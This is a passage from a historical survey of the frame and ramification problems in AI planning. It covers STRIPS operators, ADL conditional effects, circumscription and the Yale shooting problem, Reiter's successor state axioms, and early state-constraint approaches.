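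Generalising plans caused a problem with the delete lists. A plan that pushes one box to P1 and a second box to P2 ends with a box in each place. If a later problem used the same box for both pushes, the stored plan seemed to leave it in two places at once, because the second push had originally moved a different box and so did not delete the result of the first. The team fixed this by making the first result hold only if the two boxes were different.

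PLANEX could correct a wrong prediction only if the robot's sensors had picked up the difference. It accepted the sensor reports as given and did not gather more data when it was unclear whether a fact was true. So it could not reliably make up for gaps in the operators, and Shakey's operators had at least one. The operator for blocking a doorway deletes the fact that the doorway is unblocked. The operator for pushing an object to given coordinates does not delete that fact, even if the coordinates are right in front of a door. After such a push, the planner's model would still list the doorway as unblocked, and the next step of the plan could send Shakey through it.

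## The 1980s: what the lists leave out

Shakey's doorway operator needed only one more line on its delete list. Other omissions are harder to fix because an action's effects can depend on how things are arranged when the robot performs it.

### A vase on the box

Suppose that the robot and BOX2 are at c, with a vase on the box, and the robot pushes the box to b. The push operator of 1971 moves the robot and the box in the model and leaves all other formulas alone:

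```
Before                After push(BOX2, c, b)

ATR(c)                ATR(b)
AT(BOX2, c)           AT(BOX2, b)
AT(VASE, c)           AT(VASE, c)
ON(VASE, BOX2)        ON(VASE, BOX2)
```

The vase is now at b, but in the model it is still at c, and also on a box that is at b. If the model has a general rule that an object on a box is in the same place as the box, the theorem prover can derive that the vase is at b. Having the vase at both b and c contradicts the rule that nothing is in two places, so the theorem prover can prove any goal, and every goal counts as achieved. Without the rule about boxes, the model is consistent but wrong. If the task is to bring the box to b and leave the vase at c, the planner will accept a single push as a complete plan. If the next task is to fetch the vase, the planner will send the robot to c.

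The obvious repair is to have push also delete AT(VASE, m) and add AT(VASE, n), but this moves the vase in the model even when it is not on the box. If the vase is on the floor beside the box, it still moves to b in the model. If it is in another room, there is no AT(VASE, m) to delete, but push still adds AT(VASE, b), so the vase ends up in two places.

The repair therefore needs two operators, one for pushing a box with the vase on it and one for pushing a box without it. Each needs a precondition about the vase. If the second operator had none, the planner could apply it to a box with the vase on top, and the vase would again stay behind in the model. Adding a lamp that may or may not be on the box makes four cases, and ten such objects make 1,024. Parameters reduce the number of operators somewhat, since one operator can cover "exactly one object x on the box" for any x, but each possible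 number of objects still needs its own operator. The same applies to pulling the box, lifting it or loading it onto a trolley.

Another repair is to make the vase's position a derived fact. The model then records only what the vase is standing on, and the planner computes the vase's position from that of its support. The push operator needs no change, because ON(VASE, BOX2) and AT(BOX2, b) together imply that the vase is at b. This also works for a flower in the vase, and for every other action that moves the box.

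However, the robot can also move the vase directly, for example by taking it off the box and putting it on the floor at d. An operator that only adds AT(VASE, d) would set a fact that the planner is supposed to compute, and the planner would still compute the position as b as long as ON(VASE, BOX2) is in the model. The operator has to replace that formula with one that records the vase's position on the floor. The vase's position is then derived when it is on a box and primitive when it is on the floor, and every operator that moves the vase must handle both cases.

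Treating each spot on the floor as a kind of support would simplify this, but it would not help when a dependency runs in both directions. If two carts are coupled, pulling either one moves the other, so neither cart's position is the natural choice to treat as primitive. If only the first cart's position is primitive, the operator for pulling the second cart has to work out the first cart's new position and update that.

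Derived facts also take time to recompute. In *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, McCarthy discussed a block x that is clear exactly when no other block is on it. Nilsson had suggested to him that such facts might persist from one situation to the next. McCarthy thought this was obviously possible when an action moves a block w onto a block z and neither is x. That is right if x is already clear. If x is covered, the program must also check whether w was on it, because moving w away makes x clear. To use the shortcut, someone must therefore work out again which actions affect which facts.

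### When a true fact causes a false prediction

A planner whose model contains only boxes may never make a false prediction. But if someone adds the true facts that a vase is at c and that it is on BOX2, the planner's prediction for the next push will be false. Lifschitz had pointed out this problem to McCarthy, who called it a defect of all systems that update their facts by means other than deduction. Deduction in classical logic avoids it because true premises never lead to a false conclusion.

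In his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy wrote that programs like STRIPS work, when they do, because someone has "debugged" their collection of facts. He thought they achieved their performance in a limited domain by being too specialised, a weakness that AI researchers called brittleness. He also remarked that someone who only tells a system facts need not understand much about how it works. That had been the idea behind the Advice Taker, but it does not hold for STRIPS, because anyone who tells it about the vase must also check every operator that could move the vase.

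Lifschitz worked out when such a system is reliable in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987). Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, later formalised his theory in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theory compares two things: the operator, which changes the model, and the action itself, which changes the world. In the Isabelle version, an operator is *sound* relative to an action if the action is possible in every state where the precondition holds, and the state it leads to always meets four conditions:

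1. Every atomic fact that was true before and is not on the delete list is still true.
2. Every atomic fact that was false before and is not on the add list is still false.
3. Everything on the add list is true.
4. Everything on the delete list is false, unless it is also on the add list.

An atomic fact is a single statement such as AT(BOX2, b), without "and", "or" or "not". The model may contain only atomic facts, and any atomic fact missing from it counts as false, which is known as the closed-world assumption. The model therefore cannot contain the formula for "BOX2 is not at b", which caused trouble earlier. Instead, the planner infers that BOX2 is not at b when AT(BOX2, b) is missing, and stops inferring it once a push adds AT(BOX2, b).

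Because of this restriction, the model cannot express partial knowledge, such as that a box is either at c or at d. Years later, Lin and Reiter wrote in *How to Progress a Database II* that it was still unclear what an add or delete list should mean when the model is incomplete. To settle the question, they defined STRIPS-like systems within the situation calculus.

Lifschitz's theorem is about whole plans. Suppose the initial model is correct and every operator is sound relative to the action it describes. If STRIPS accepts a plan, the robot can carry out all its actions in order, and the final model correctly describes the resulting state. *Soundness theorem for the STRIPS semantics*, part of the Isabelle work, proves this one action at a time. If the model is correct before an action and the operator is sound, the model is correct afterwards, so the next action also starts from a correct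 model.

The push operator fails the first condition because it makes AT(VASE, c) false although the delete list omits it, and fails the second because it makes AT(VASE, b) true although the add list omits it. Soundness covers *every* state in which the precondition holds, so one possible state with a vase on the box makes the operator unsound. The theorem then guarantees nothing about a plan that uses this push, even if the box is empty. Adding the precondition that nothing is on the box restores soundness, but the robot then has to unload the box before every push.

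The first two conditions amount to the STRIPS assumption, stated as a requirement on the world. So the theorem assumes that the lists are complete, and a proof checker cannot determine whether they are, because that depends on the actual room. Abdulaziz and Lammich also prove that the operators are sound in every well-formed problem written in the STRIPS part of PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a common notation for planning problems. However, the "action" in this second theorem is a function that they define from the lists themselves, so it changes exactly what the lists mention. A push operator that omits the vase still counts as sound, because in a world defined this way the vase stays behind. Their verified plan checker likewise tests a plan against the description.

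Complete lists are realistic in some domains. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, recommend STRIPS for domains such as robot soccer, where plans are short and people know all the indirect effects. In other domains, a simplified description can be badly misleading. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real-world problem can produce a STRIPS-like model that has no solution, or whose solutions are wrong for the real problem.

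### Sixteen laws for three lamps

Even someone who knows all the indirect effects may have trouble writing them down. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, counted what this takes for electric circuits. The simplest one has two switches and a lamp, and the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed. Thielscher describes actions by laws similar to STRIPS operators. Each law has a condition that must hold beforehand, and an effect that replaces it. If the laws have to include the lamp, toggling switch 1 takes four of them:

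| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp | Effect of toggling switch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | off | switch 1 closes |
| open | closed | off | switch 1 closes, lamp goes on |
| closed | open | off | switch 1 opens |
| closed | closed | on | switch 1 opens, lamp goes off |

Without the lamp, two laws would be enough.

Now suppose that switch 1 is part of n sub-circuits, each with a lamp and a second switch of its own. Toggling switch 1 can change any combination of the lamps, depending on which of the other switches are closed. Those switches have 2ⁿ arrangements and switch 1 has two positions, so the action needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, which is 16 for three sub-circuits and 2,048 for ten. Yet ten short statements of the same form, one for each lamp, completely describe the wiring of ten sub-circuits. The number of laws grows so fast because each law has to give all the effects of the action together,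 which requires a separate law for every combination of effects.

Thielscher's other objection is that a new dependency may force someone to rewrite all the existing laws. Suppose one of the ten lamps shines on a light detector, which responds only if it is active. The lamp comes on in 512 of the 2,048 laws, and someone must now split each of these into one law for an active detector and one for an inactive detector, even though the wiring and the switch have not changed.

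### ADL and conditional effects

Pednault had already offered a way to avoid much of this multiplication. According to Swartout's report, *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, participants at the October 1987 workshop agreed that the STRIPS representation was too simple for some domains. But they also saw that a more expressive language could slow planners down, perhaps without improving their predictions. In *ADL* (short for Action Description Language), Pednault (1989) looked for what the subtitle calls the middle ground between STRIPS and the situation calculus.

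An operator in ADL can have conditional effects, which occur only if a stated condition holds when the robot performs the action. The condition can also range over all objects. Pednault's best-known example, which the manual *PDDL* uses to introduce its notation, is a briefcase that someone carries between home and work. Moving the briefcase moves every object that is inside it at the time. The same pattern works for the box:

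```
push(k, m, n)
    precondition:  ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)
    delete list:   ATR(m), AT(k, m)
    add list:      ATR(n), AT(k, n)
    for every object x, if ON(x, k):
                   delete AT(x, m), add AT(x, n)
```

If a vase is on BOX2, pushing the box from c to b now deletes AT(VASE, c) and adds AT(VASE, b). If the vase is beside the box or in another room, its position stays the same. One operator covers an empty box, a box with a vase, and a box with any selection of ten objects. The vase's position is still a primitive fact, so an operator that moves the vase directly can change it as usual, provided it also deletes ON(VASE, BOX2) when the vase leaves the box.

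The circuit benefits even more. All the conditions below refer to the state before the action:

```
toggle switch 1
    if switch 1 is open:     it closes
    if switch 1 is closed:   it opens
    for every sub-circuit i whose own switch is closed:
        if switch 1 is open:     lamp i goes on
        if switch 1 is closed:   lamp i goes off
```

The description is the same length for any number of sub-circuits. Even if someone writes out the effects for each lamp separately, ten sub-circuits need 22 conditional effects instead of 2,048 laws, because each lamp has its own condition and the combinations no longer need separate laws.

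Chains of effects are more awkward. Suppose the vase holds a flower, recorded as ON(FLOWER, VASE). The flower is not directly on the box, so the condition ON(x, k) does not apply to it, and in the model it stays at c while the vase goes to b. The vase's move cannot trigger a further effect on the flower, because the planner tests all the conditions in the state before the push. The programmer has to extend the condition to objects that are on something on the box, then to objects on those, and so on, or use a fact such as "x is somewhere above k", which the planner then has to keep up to date as well.

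Conditional effects also do little about Thielscher's second objection. Suppose the robot has 12 actions that can move a box, and each has a conditional effect for objects on top of the box. If things tied to the box with string also move with it, all 12 operators need another conditional effect. Five such dependencies take up to 60 conditional effects, and a thirteenth action would need five more. If the author forgets one, the planner leaves an outdated fact in the model, just as it did with the original push operator. The ramification problem is how to avoid repeating these effects by stating each dependency once, as a constraint that holds in every state, and having the planner work out the consequences for each action.

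A dependency that is only implicit in the operators' lists is also hard to recover from them. In a world of blocks, moving block x from y to z deletes on(x, y) and clear(z), and adds on(x, z) and clear(y). The lists are consistent with the rule that a block with something on it is not clear, but they do not state it. Foo and colleagues try to recover such rules by assuming that a fact an action adds and a fact it deletes cannot both be true. For this move, their method produces the correct rule that a block with something on it is not clear. It also produces the false rule that two blocks are never clear at the same time, so these candidate rules need further tests.

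### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) made the missing indirect effect famous among philosophers with a story about three robots. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans the action PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) and gets the battery out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

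The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of those to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

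R1 makes the same mistake as the planner did with the vase, and a conditional effect for everything on the wagon would have prevented it. The other two robots have the knowledge they need but run out of time before they can use it. Better operators would not help R1D1, because it would still have no way to tell which of the countless true conclusions are worth drawing. R2D1 can tell, but only by examining each one.

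Dennett used "frame problem" for the whole difficulty of planning in real time with a large store of knowledge, though he acknowledged that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower. In his example, someone making a midnight snack of a turkey sandwich and a beer relies on facts too obvious to notice, such as that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. People know an enormous number of such facts and somehow find the few they need quickly enough to act. Dennett offered no solution, but he argued that philosophers had overlooked the problem because they took this ability for granted, whereas AI researchers start with a machine that knows nothing.

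Drew McDermott, a planning researcher at Yale, described how most AI programs of the time avoided the fate of the last two robots. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this "sleeping dog" strategy, the program updates the parts of its model that represent what has changed and leaves the rest alone without examining it. STRIPS had worked this way since 1971. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. There may be a spoon in the cup, but the robot doesn't consider it because its goal doesn't directly involve a spoon.

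This makes planning fast, but it can leave the robot with an outdated belief about the spoon. Often the belief will do no harm, and the robot can correct it the next time it sees the spoon. But R1's goal of getting the battery out of the room did not directly involve the bomb either, so a rule that lets a robot disregard the spoon would also have let R1 disregard the bomb.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected more generally that a robot can safely leave the rest of its model alone only if it has already revised everything its action affected, and it is unclear how the robot could ever establish that it has. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Considering only the relevant facts does not solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. A robot that takes out a cup to make tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one that takes it out to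 clean the cupboard needs to know that the shelf underneath is now exposed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, since the robot would have to recognise which context it was in, and to do that it would need to know which features were relevant to identifying the context.

McDermott replied that people make mistakes too. Novice chess players often overlook a consequence of a move even though they have all the information they need to foresee it, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a robot never miss anything. Fodor answered that this still doesn't explain where to stop checking for consequences. Both points seem right. Occasional mistakes are acceptable in a planner, but its designers still have to decide which consequences it will check, and these should include whether a bomb on the wagon will move with it.

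Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The encyclopedia notes that this change is easy to describe concisely. A planner could treat "is a fridgeon" as a derived fact and update only the state of the fridge. But this again depends on someone choosing suitable primitive facts, and Fodor wanted to know what justifies the choice.

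McCarthy, apparently responding to an earlier version of Dennett's essay, proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the general one. He agreed with McDermott that formal non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem.

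## 1980 to 1991: stating in logic that most things stay the same

McCarthy and McDermott were optimistic because of new logics of default reasoning. In 1980, one volume of *Artificial Intelligence* contained three of them: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a non-monotonic logic by McDermott and Jon Doyle. Each lets a program draw a conclusion in the absence of contrary evidence and withdraw it if such evidence appears. Inertia, the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, seemed an ideal use for these logics. But in October 1985 McDermott and Steve Hanks, a colleague at Yale, circulated a simple example in which all three failed.

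### As few abnormalities as possible

McCarthy's *Circumscription* formalises a kind of jumping to conclusions, in which a program assumes that the objects it can show to have a certain property are the only ones that have it. His motive was the qualification problem. He wanted a program to be able to assume, for example, that the only obstacles to a telephone call are the ones it knows about. He had already tried the idea on the frame problem in a 1978 note, *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem*. There he wanted the rule for blocks that move to imply, once circumscribed, that all other blocks stay put, but he had to allow for blocks that move only because they are attached to something else.

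McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, introduced a predicate ab, for "abnormal". Slightly simplified, his axioms for moving and painting objects are:

```
¬ab(position, x, a, s)  →  position(x, result(a, s)) = position(x, s)
¬ab(colour, x, a, s)    →  colour(x, result(a, s)) = colour(x, s)
ab(position, x, move(x, p), s)
ab(colour, x, paint(x, c), s)
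```

An object stays where it is when action a happens unless something is abnormal about its position, and the same rule applies to its colour. Moving an object is abnormal for its position, and painting it is abnormal for its colour. McCarthy kept these aspects separate because nearly everything is abnormal in some way, and painting an object should not cancel the assumption that it stays in place.

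The axioms do not yet rule out further abnormalities, such as a change of colour during a move. Circumscription does this by considering only minimal models. A model is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. McCarthy expressed this as a formula. If A(ab, F) stands for all the axioms, and F for the fluents whose values may vary, the formula is:

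```
A(ab, F)  ∧  ∀ab′ ∀F′ [ A(ab′, F′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z))
                         →  ∀z (ab(z) ≡ ab′(z)) ]
```

In words, the axioms are true, and no proper subset of the abnormalities would satisfy them, whatever values the fluents take.

Suppose again that someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms require an abnormality in colour during the painting and one in position during the move, and no others, so in every minimal model the object stays blue when it is moved. If someone later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint is abnormal for its colour, the old axioms don't need to change. McCarthy wrote that axioms of this kind solved the frame problem for a world of blocks that can be moved and painted.

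A statement can be true in some minimal models of a theory and false in others. In an example of Reiter's, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. He is an abnormal Quaker in some minimal models and an abnormal Republican in others, so circumscription does not determine whether he is a pacifist. McCarthy was content with this, since the premises give no reason to prefer either answer.

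### Load, wait, shoot

The example from Yale looks just as harmless. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a gun and a person, whom later writers call Fred:

```
1. holds(alive, s0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s)  →  ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s)  →  holds(f, result(a, s))
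```

Fred is alive at the start. Loading the gun makes it loaded. When the gun is loaded, shooting Fred kills him, and the fact that he is alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting. Under axiom 4, the inertia axiom, any fact f that is true before an action a is still true afterwards, unless f is abnormal with respect to a.

Someone now loads the gun, waits for a while and shoots. Let s1, s2 and s3 be the situations after these three actions. No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the gun should still be loaded in s2 and Fred should be dead in s3. But there are two minimal models:

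| | After loading (s1) | After waiting (s2) | After shooting (s3) | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred dies | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | "alive" during the shooting |
| Fred survives | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | "loaded" during the waiting |

Both models satisfy the axioms, and both are minimal because each has just one abnormality and every model has at least one. The gun is loaded in s1, so without an abnormality it would still be loaded in s2, and axiom 3 would then produce an abnormality when someone shoots.

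The model in which Fred survives comes from applying inertia backwards. If we first assume that nothing abnormal happens to Fred during the shooting, then by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in s2. But it was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4 something abnormal must have happened to it during the waiting. Assuming normality in one place forces an abnormality in another, as it also does when we reason forwards from s0.

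Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in both models. Fred is therefore alive in s1 and s2, but little more follows about s3 than that he is alive or dead. As in the Nixon case, the two models disagree, but here everyone knows which answer is right. The same problem would arise for a robot that plans to pick up a key, wait, and then unlock a door. In one minimal model the key disappears from its hand while it waits and the door stays locked, so the robot cannot prove that its plan will work.

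Painting caused no such trouble because painting an object is abnormal for its colour whatever else is true. Shooting is abnormal for Fred only if the gun is loaded, so a model can avoid that abnormality by including a different one, in which the gun becomes unloaded. McCarthy's own blocks example has similar conditions, since a block moves only if its top and its destination are clear. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this theory too has minimal models that McCarthy did not intend.

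### Why the example mattered

Researchers had long assumed that the new logics would handle inertia, so many had used default rules informally. Hanks and McDermott tested the assumption on about the simplest case possible. They got the same two outcomes when they replaced circumscription with Reiter's logic or McDermott's own, and when they replaced the situation calculus with a different representation of time. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987) expanded a paper that had won a best paper award at the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

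They concluded that people prefer the model in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called such models chronologically minimal. Circumscription cannot express this preference, because it only compares sets of abnormalities by whether one contains the other. The set containing only Fred's death and the set containing only the unexplained unloading share no members, so neither counts as smaller.

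Shoham designed a logic around the order of time, and Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could minimise earlier abnormalities first. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such methods could deal with the shooting, but they thought circumscription had lost its original appeal as a simple addition to logic that would give sensible conclusions in any domain. Now someone had to know the right conclusions beforehand and look for a version of circumscription that produced them. A preference for late changes is also not always right. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years pass between the waiting and the shot, it is reasonable to expect that the gun is no longer loaded.

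McCarthy replied in January 1986 in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He agreed that the problem was important, but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general conclusions about logic from so little evidence. He suggested that different axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects, might work in all three systems. This seems fair as a criticism of the general claim, and several repairs did follow, but it did not fix the axioms he had already published. McDermott, meanwhile, had turned against the much larger effort, proposed by Hayes in 1978, to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. He criticised it in *A critique of pure reason* (1987).

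By 1989 there had been so many responses to the shooting problem that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add. They proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

### Listing what could have caused a change

Andrew Haas took a different route in 1987 and did without defaults altogether. Where a frame axiom starts from an action, Haas started from a change and listed the actions that could have produced it. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the method and called such statements explanation closure axioms. For a robot that can let go of an object only by putting it down or dropping it, one of them is:

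```
holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s))  →  a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)
```

Suppose the robot is holding a box and walks across the room. It can stop holding the box only by putting it down or dropping it. Walking is neither, so the robot is still holding the box. The proof uses only classical logic and the premise that actions with different names are different.

One such axiom replaces the separate frame axioms for all the actions that do not affect holding. Schubert argued that the saving is general, because a given action does not change most fluents and usually only a few actions change any given fluent. The closure axioms should therefore take up about as much space as the effect statements. Writing them roughly means changing each "if" to "if and only if".

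Schubert added that this was an oversimplification, and that the difference was an advantage. Suppose that dropping an object breaks it if it is fragile, and that nobody knows whether a certain cup is fragile. A closure axiom can state that if an object breaks, the robot must have dropped it. After the robot drops the cup, this axiom correctly leaves open whether the cup broke. Circumscription, which minimises change, would imply that the cup is intact and therefore was never fragile. Schubert had a similar worry about which objects are next to each other. Hardly anyone can write effect statements for all the changes in this relation, but default methods treat whatever list they are given as complete.

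### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, turned these ideas into a recipe. From Pednault he took the practice of collecting, for each fluent, the conditions under which actions make it true or false, and from Haas and Schubert the closure axioms. The recipe begins by combining all the effect statements about a fluent F into two. Write makes(a, s) for the condition that doing a in s makes F true, and unmakes(a, s) for the condition that it makes F false. Assuming that a is possible in s, the effect statements are:

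```
1. makes(a, s)    →   F(result(a, s))
2. unmakes(a, s)  →  ¬F(result(a, s))
```

The next two statements say that there is no other way for F to change:

```
3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s))   →  makes(a, s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s))   →  unmakes(a, s)
```

As long as no action makes F both true and false at once, these four statements are together equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom for F:

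```
F(result(a, s))  ≡  makes(a, s)  ∨  ( F(s) ∧ ¬unmakes(a, s) )
```

F is true after a exactly when a makes it true, or when it was already true and a does not make it false. This follows from the four statements. If F is true after a, there are two cases: either F was false before, so a made it true (statement 3), or F was true before, so a did not make it false (statement 2). Conversely, if a makes F true, F is true afterwards (statement 1), and if F was true and a does not make it false, F is still true (statement 4).

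For the position of a box, the axiom is as follows, where the only action that changes positions is a push:

```
at(x, p, result(a, s))  ≡  ∃q [ a = push(x, q, p) ]
                           ∨ ( at(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃q [ a = push(x, p, q) ∧ q ≠ p ] )
```

Object x is at p after an action if the robot has just pushed it there, or if it was already there and the robot has not pushed it elsewhere. Suppose box 1 is at B and the robot pushes box 2 from C to B. Box 1 is still at B, because it was already there and the robot has not pushed it elsewhere. The axiom gives the same result for painting, climbing or making tea, although none of these actions appears in it. It has the same form as McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS, but it describes where the boxes are rather than what a database contains.

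The shooting problem also disappears. With Hanks and McDermott's actions, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was already loaded. Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not shooting him with a loaded gun. So the gun is still loaded after the wait, and Fred dies. This solution doesn't use minimisation, so Fred's death can't be avoided by having the gun become unloaded during the wait.

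In the earlier example with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, Reiter's method replaces the 99,700 frame axioms with 1,000 successor state axioms, one per fluent, which include the 300 changes. It also needs 100 precondition axioms and a way to establish that the actions are all different. Giving each action its own number, a device McCarthy had described for names in 1985, avoids the 4,950 axioms needed to state this for every pair. Adding another action that changes three fluents would mean editing three existing axioms instead of writing 997 new frame axioms.

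The saving is only in writing, since, as Thielscher pointed out, these axioms leave the inferential frame problem unsolved.

### The completeness assumption

Reiter's subtitle describes his method as "a simple solution (sometimes)". It works when the effect statements cover every way a fluent can change, as statements 3 and 4 assert. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, which discusses Reiter's method, calls this the generalised completeness assumption. Its example is a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. Given the assumption, a program can derive the axioms.

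The assumption fails when an action has an indirect effect. If there is a vase on box 2 and the robot pushes the box from C to B, the position axiom implies that the vase is still at C, because nobody pushed the vase. The same error occurs in STRIPS, but here the false conclusion follows from the premises. Adding that x also moves when the robot pushes whatever x is standing on repairs the axiom, but someone has to think of this, as with the conditional effects in ADL.

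Although inertia has exceptions and classical logic does not let anyone withdraw a conclusion, classical logic can handle inertia because people make the default assumption before they use the logic to reason. When they compile the effect statements into successor state axioms, they assume that the list of causes is complete. If they learn of a new cause, they must change the axioms and compile again. McCarthy had suggested in 1985 that circumscription could be seen in this way, as compiling a non-monotonic language into ordinary logic.

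### Fodor's objection to inertia

Researchers usually justified inertia by observing that most things stay the same when someone acts. Fodor thought this was unwarranted. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change most of what is in a room. A more serious difficulty is that whether "most things" stay the same depends on which predicates one uses. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so by that predicate, switching on the fridge changes every particle.

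Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, replied that fridgeons pose no difficulty for logic, because one short formula covers them all. But he conceded Fodor's metaphysical point that inertia is justified only for the right choice of objects and predicates, and that it is unclear what principle makes a choice right.

Shanahan compared this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the predicate "grue", which applies to green things before some time t and to blue things after it. A default of inertia gives different predictions depending on the vocabulary. Before t, a green emerald is also grue. If things normally keep their colour, it will be green after t, but if they normally stay grue, it will be blue.

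This objection applies less to Reiter's axioms than to circumscription, because the axioms do not assume that most things stay the same. They list what changes each fluent, and the list for "grue" would have to include the passing of time t. The objection still applies to the axioms' length, since they are short only if each action affects few of the chosen fluents. Schubert acknowledged that it would be nice to have a proof that the right vocabulary always has this property, and a method for finding that vocabulary. He thought Fodor was demanding this and more, whereas most AI researchers took a more practical view.

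### How much is solved

Shanahan considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved" and no longer a serious obstacle, even for researchers who work strictly in logic. His judgment applies to the problem that McCarthy and Hayes stated in 1969, but not to the wider question of relevance that Dennett and Fodor raised.

Reiter's 1991 axioms alone do not justify the verdict, which depends on later extensions and rival approaches. According to Shanahan, a full solution must also work for simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Brachman and Levesque note that the basic situation calculus cannot express two actions at once or a continuous process. It also leaves out events that the planner does not know about. For actions with uncertain outcomes, such as tossing a coin, Boutilier and Friedman found that they had to abandon some of the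 main intuitions behind Reiter's solution.

One of those rivals was Reiter's own 1980 proposal, which he called the frame default. It concludes that a fact true before an action is still true afterwards if that is consistent to assume. Nobody had tested it on a specific domain by 1987, and after the shooting problem it looked like a dead end. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had not tested it either, since their version in default logic still minimised abnormality. Researchers later combined the frame default with effects written as one-way rules. A program can then infer from a loaded gun that Fred will die, but it avoids the unwanted outcome because it cannot infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded.

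By 2001 the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Its developers stated only that flipping a switch changes its position, and left the program to derive the other effects from rules about how the system works. Lifschitz gives this as the reason they did not use explanation closure, which is hard to extend to actions with indirect effects.

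## 1987 to 1994: deriving indirect effects from constraints on states

The simplest kind of rule from which a program can derive indirect effects is a state constraint, a formula that holds in every possible state. For Thielscher's circuit with two switches and a lamp, one constraint is enough:

```
closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2)  ≡  on(lamp)
```

The description of toggling switch 1 then needs to mention only switch 1. If the switch's new position violates the constraint, the program works out what else must have changed. The constraint does not mention any action, so it applies to every action that moves a switch, including any added later. For the robot with 12 ways of moving a box, five constraints could replace the 60 conditional effects.

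### The origin of the name

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith present the ramification problem as a counterpart of the frame problem, since it is also unreasonable to write down everything an action changes. They credit the name to Finger, as do many later writers.

According to Thielscher, Ginsberg and Smith coined the name "ramification problem" themselves, and Finger's thesis only inspired it. The thesis used "ramifications" for the logical consequences of a planner's goal, whereas the ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. A planner can use the consequences of its goal to narrow the search for a plan. For example, if the goal is to have the lamp on, both switches must be closed at the end, so the planner can reject any plan that leaves one of them open.

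### The nearest possible world

Ginsberg and Smith took the result of an action to be the nearest possible world in which its direct effects hold, an idea they based on the philosopher David Lewis's work. Their program starts with a list of facts about the current state. Some of these, usually including the state constraints, are protected, which means that the program may not remove them. It adds the action's direct effects, and if the list is now contradictory, it removes just enough unprotected facts to make it consistent. More exactly, if S is the original list, P the protected facts and C the direct effects, a set of facts T is a possible world when:

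```
C ⊆ T ⊆ S ∪ C          T contains the effects and nothing new besides
P ∩ S ⊆ T              T keeps the protected facts
T is consistent
no larger set meets these three conditions
```

McCarthy and Hayes had suggested something similar in 1969, based on Rescher's theory of counterfactuals. Ginsberg and Smith also explained how to find the facts to remove. The program looks for proofs that the direct effects are false and removes one unprotected premise from each proof.

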